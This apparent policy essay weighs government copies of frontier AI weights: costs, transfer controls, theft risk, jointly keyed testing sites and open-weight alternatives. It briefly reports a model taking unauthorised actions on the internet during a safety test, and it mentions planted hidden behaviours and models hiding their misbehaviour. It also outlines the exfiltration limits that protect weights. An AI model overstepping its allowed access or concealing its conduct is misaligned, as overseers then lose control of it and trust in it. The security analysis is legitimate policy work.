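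At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes (TB), and Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, says about 1.56 TB of memory is needed. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, the type Dell lists for K3, has a little over 2 TB. A server with eight of the previous B200 chips has slightly too little, so an agency would have to link several servers. Chips older than the B200 can load the file but must convert the numbers as they run.

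The largest closed models are probably bigger. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters and that Anthropic designed it for Google's chips. If so, an agency with Nvidia hardware would have to adapt the inference software to run the model well.

At one byte per parameter, that model would be a 10 TB file. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could move it in a little over two hours, but labs prevent this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the company's own document, lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave. With a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, the file would take about nine days to transfer, which gives the lab time to notice a theft. Sending encrypted drives with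 one courier and the key with another would probably be safer than opening a fast connection out of the lab's network.

The agency would also want proof that it had the model the lab sells. A digital fingerprint shows that a file arrived undamaged, but not that the lab sent the right one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the agency could use a similar tool to compare its copy with the commercial service. The order should also cover any classifiers the agency wants, because the safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 are not in the weights.

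### What a copy would cost

This estimate is for a hypothetical agency that wants to run a 10 TB model for a few thousand officials and a research team. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has about 20 TB of memory, according to the LessWrong commenter, so it can run one copy of the model and use the remaining memory for conversations in progress. The agency buys two racks for officials, one for researchers and one as a spare. The prices, power use and staffing are assumptions.

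| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Four racks at $5 million each, replaced after four years | $5 million |
| Electricity | 730 kilowatts including cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.6 million |
| Secure building | $40 million, spread over ten years | $4 million |
| Staff | 40 engineers, operators and guards at $400,000 each | $16 million |
| Total | | About $26 million |

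Staff account for most of the cost, so a smaller model would not save much. At the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for K3, the same money would buy about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 170 million for each of 10,000 officials. A closed model may cost several times more per token, but few offices would use that many tokens. An agency would need a reason other than price to run its own copy, such as secrecy or independence from the supplier.

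Retraining needs more hardware. A common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computers must store gradients and running averages as well as the weights. For this model that comes to 160 TB, or eight racks, not counting the training examples. Training a small adapter instead would take far less memory and may be enough to remove most refusals.

### Staff and updates

An agency can hire people who know how to run large models, but those who know this particular model work for the lab. As with mRNA vaccines, the files would not include their know-how. The agency could probably get the model running without their help, since engineers at many companies already run large open-weight models. It would have more trouble explaining a strange result or telling whether its own changes had caused it.

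A government would also need people who can contain the model. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute is among the world's most experienced government testers, so an agency that had just received its first set of weights would probably make worse mistakes.

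The agency's copy would then gradually become outdated. Unless the order covered later versions, the agency would have to go back to court or train a successor. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) cites a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei that a single frontier training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan thinks such figures are inflated and points to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure leaves out much of the research and hardware behind the model, so it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. An order that covered updates would cost much less than training a successor, but the agency would have to transfer, test and secure each new version.

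### The risk of theft

The usual measure of weight security is a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

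According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The rating may therefore be imprecise, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own August report, in which the company says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new hacking methods. The company adds that no frontier developer meets that standard.

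A government could not quickly build much better security for the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to plan. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. Intelligence agencies have a head start because they already have isolated networks and vetted staff, but they have also failed to protect sensitive material. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign states soon used them. The WannaCry attack, which relied on one of the tools, disrupted hospitals across Britain.

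Even a very secure government copy adds to the risk, because the lab keeps its own. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the lab's copy and a 2% chance of stealing the government's. If the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one copy rises from 10% to 11.8%. If the agency also gave copies to nine contractors with security as good as its own, the chance would rise to about 26%. If a leak costs the lab $6 billion, as in the earlier example, the government's copy alone adds an expected loss of $108 million a year, about four times the cost of running it. The agency could instead reduce the overall risk by helping the lab cut its own from 10% to 7%.

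Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept the model indefinitely.

API access can also leak a model's capabilities. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that in September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training imitations on the outputs of American models. A lab can make this harder by monitoring accounts and shortening the reasoning it shows users. Anthropic expects that closing off such routes will make stealing the weights more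 attractive.

If the government also took the training code and hired some of the lab's researchers, it would have to protect the ideas behind the model as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these ideas. They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents. The stricter levels restrict remote work, travel and communication, which few AI researchers would welcome.

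### A government copy, the lab's premises or a shared site

Testing on the lab's premises creates no new copy of the weights, and the lab's staff are nearby when something goes wrong. However, the lab can end the visit, and it can see what the testers do. Being observed matters little for most safety research, but a government testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may not want to show the lab its questions.

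Keeping a copy of the weights in a government building solves both problems but gives thieves another target. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, accepts that deeper access would bring this problem and recommends that a regulator set up its own information and personnel security before licensing begins.

A jointly run site could be a reasonable compromise. The lab would install an encrypted copy of the model on computers with no outside connection, and starting it would require two keys, one held by the lab and one by the government. Testers could bring in prompts and tools, use white-box methods and take out results after a check for secrets. Neither side could copy or retrain the model alone. The closest existing arrangement is probably OpenAI's deployment on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, although that was set up to use the model for research, not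 to inspect it.

Whether such a site is practical depends on how well a frontier model runs in isolation. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they slowed its staff, and it planned to run models in isolation "in the near future". It had not focused on physical security to match. Running a finished model in isolation is much easier than training one that way, and testers mostly need to run models, not train them.

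*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a starting point for the rules. The study, which Google supported, is about private evaluators, but much of it would apply to officials. It recommends giving testers only the access a task requires, and only for a limited time. One of its seven risk categories is access that outlasts the project, which is easy to overlook when a visiting team has accounts on several systems.

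The two keys would also give each side a veto. A lab that disliked a test could delay it by withholding its key, so the agreement would have to specify when the lab must use its key and who settles disputes. The site would still hold an extra copy of the weights. Tests that involve no state secrets are better run on the lab's own premises.

### Who should control a powerful model

Supporters of public control worry about depending on a private supplier, as Emil Michael and Judge Katsas did in the dispute over Claude. Grogan argues that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", because no supplier can then withdraw it.

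Unreleased models add to this worry. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily use an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other internal work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Model 2's improvement was noticeable but smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Anthropic is hardly hoarding a critical system. But a lab could do so one day, and the public might not find out.

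The main argument against a government holding the weights starts from Amodei's objection to mass surveillance. A government with its own copy would not be bound by the limits in Anthropic's contract and could retrain the model to remove its refusals. Surveillance on a national scale used to require thousands of analysts, any of whom could object, resign or talk to a journalist. With an unrestricted model, a small group of loyal officials might be enough.

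Both arguments describe a real danger, but neither establishes who should hold the weights. The government can exercise public control without holding a copy. For example, it could require labs to spend more on security, as Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants it to do. A supplier's limits also do not always protect the public, since a company can change its terms and voters cannot remove its chief executive.

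As safeguards, Amodei relied on written limits on particular uses, while the Center for American Progress prefers disclosure and review by the courts and Congress. A law on government copies of the weights could include all of these. It could also require a log of every use, open to an outside inspector, approval from a second body before anyone retrains the model, and a date for deleting the copy.

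Those rules would work only if the government was willing to obey them. A key held by the lab would be harder to bypass, but it would give a company the kind of veto Hegseth refused to accept. That veto is tolerable at a testing site, where the worst result is a delayed test. For a model used in combat, a government will probably insist on a copy it can run without the company's permission. The strongest remaining protection would then be to let the government run the model but not alter it.

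### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government or researcher can already download a strong model, examine every parameter, retrain it and run it for as long as they like. They need no court order, and the supplier cannot cut them off. Kimi K3 is too large for most university groups to run, but its predecessor, K2.6, fits on a single server of older chips, according to Thunder Compute.

Moonshot's own results put K3 close to the best closed models available in July. It scored 93.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On research-level physics problems it scored 23.4%, well below Fable 5's 28.6% and Sol's 32.3%. Some comparisons overstate K3's relative performance. For example, it beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on long software tasks, but Fable 5's safeguards had triggered a fallback on 35% of those tasks.

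Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. These comparisons cannot include models that labs keep secret, so the real gap is probably larger.

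Judging by the same figures, an order for a single set of weights would gain the government little. If the gap stays at four months, a free model will match the seized one about four months after the lab released it. A legal fight over the order could easily last longer. Only an order that included updates, or one for an unreleased model, would give the government a lasting advantage.

A government that depends on open weights could lose access to new models, because the leading open models come from Chinese companies that can stop publishing them. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, releasing weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence even though it lacks the chips to serve every user itself, so the practice may end if the company's circumstances change. A model running on a government's own computers may also behave maliciously if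 an untrusted party trained it, as the security specialist ekr (2026) warns in a draft policy paper. The experiments with planted behaviours suggest that ordinary testing could miss this. An agency could reasonably use K3 for research on an isolated network while keeping it out of military planning.

Open-weight models are most useful to safety researchers for questions about methods. A team can plant a hidden goal in a model and see which tools find it, or measure how little retraining it takes to remove the model's refusals. The team can publish everything without a lab's approval, and others can repeat the work on the same weights.

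Findings from K3 may not apply to a closed model with different training. Researchers cannot learn from K3 whether Fable 5's classifiers work, whether the next GPT model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, or how closely OpenAI watches its own agents. K3 would not have helped them explain July's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a model that only OpenAI had.
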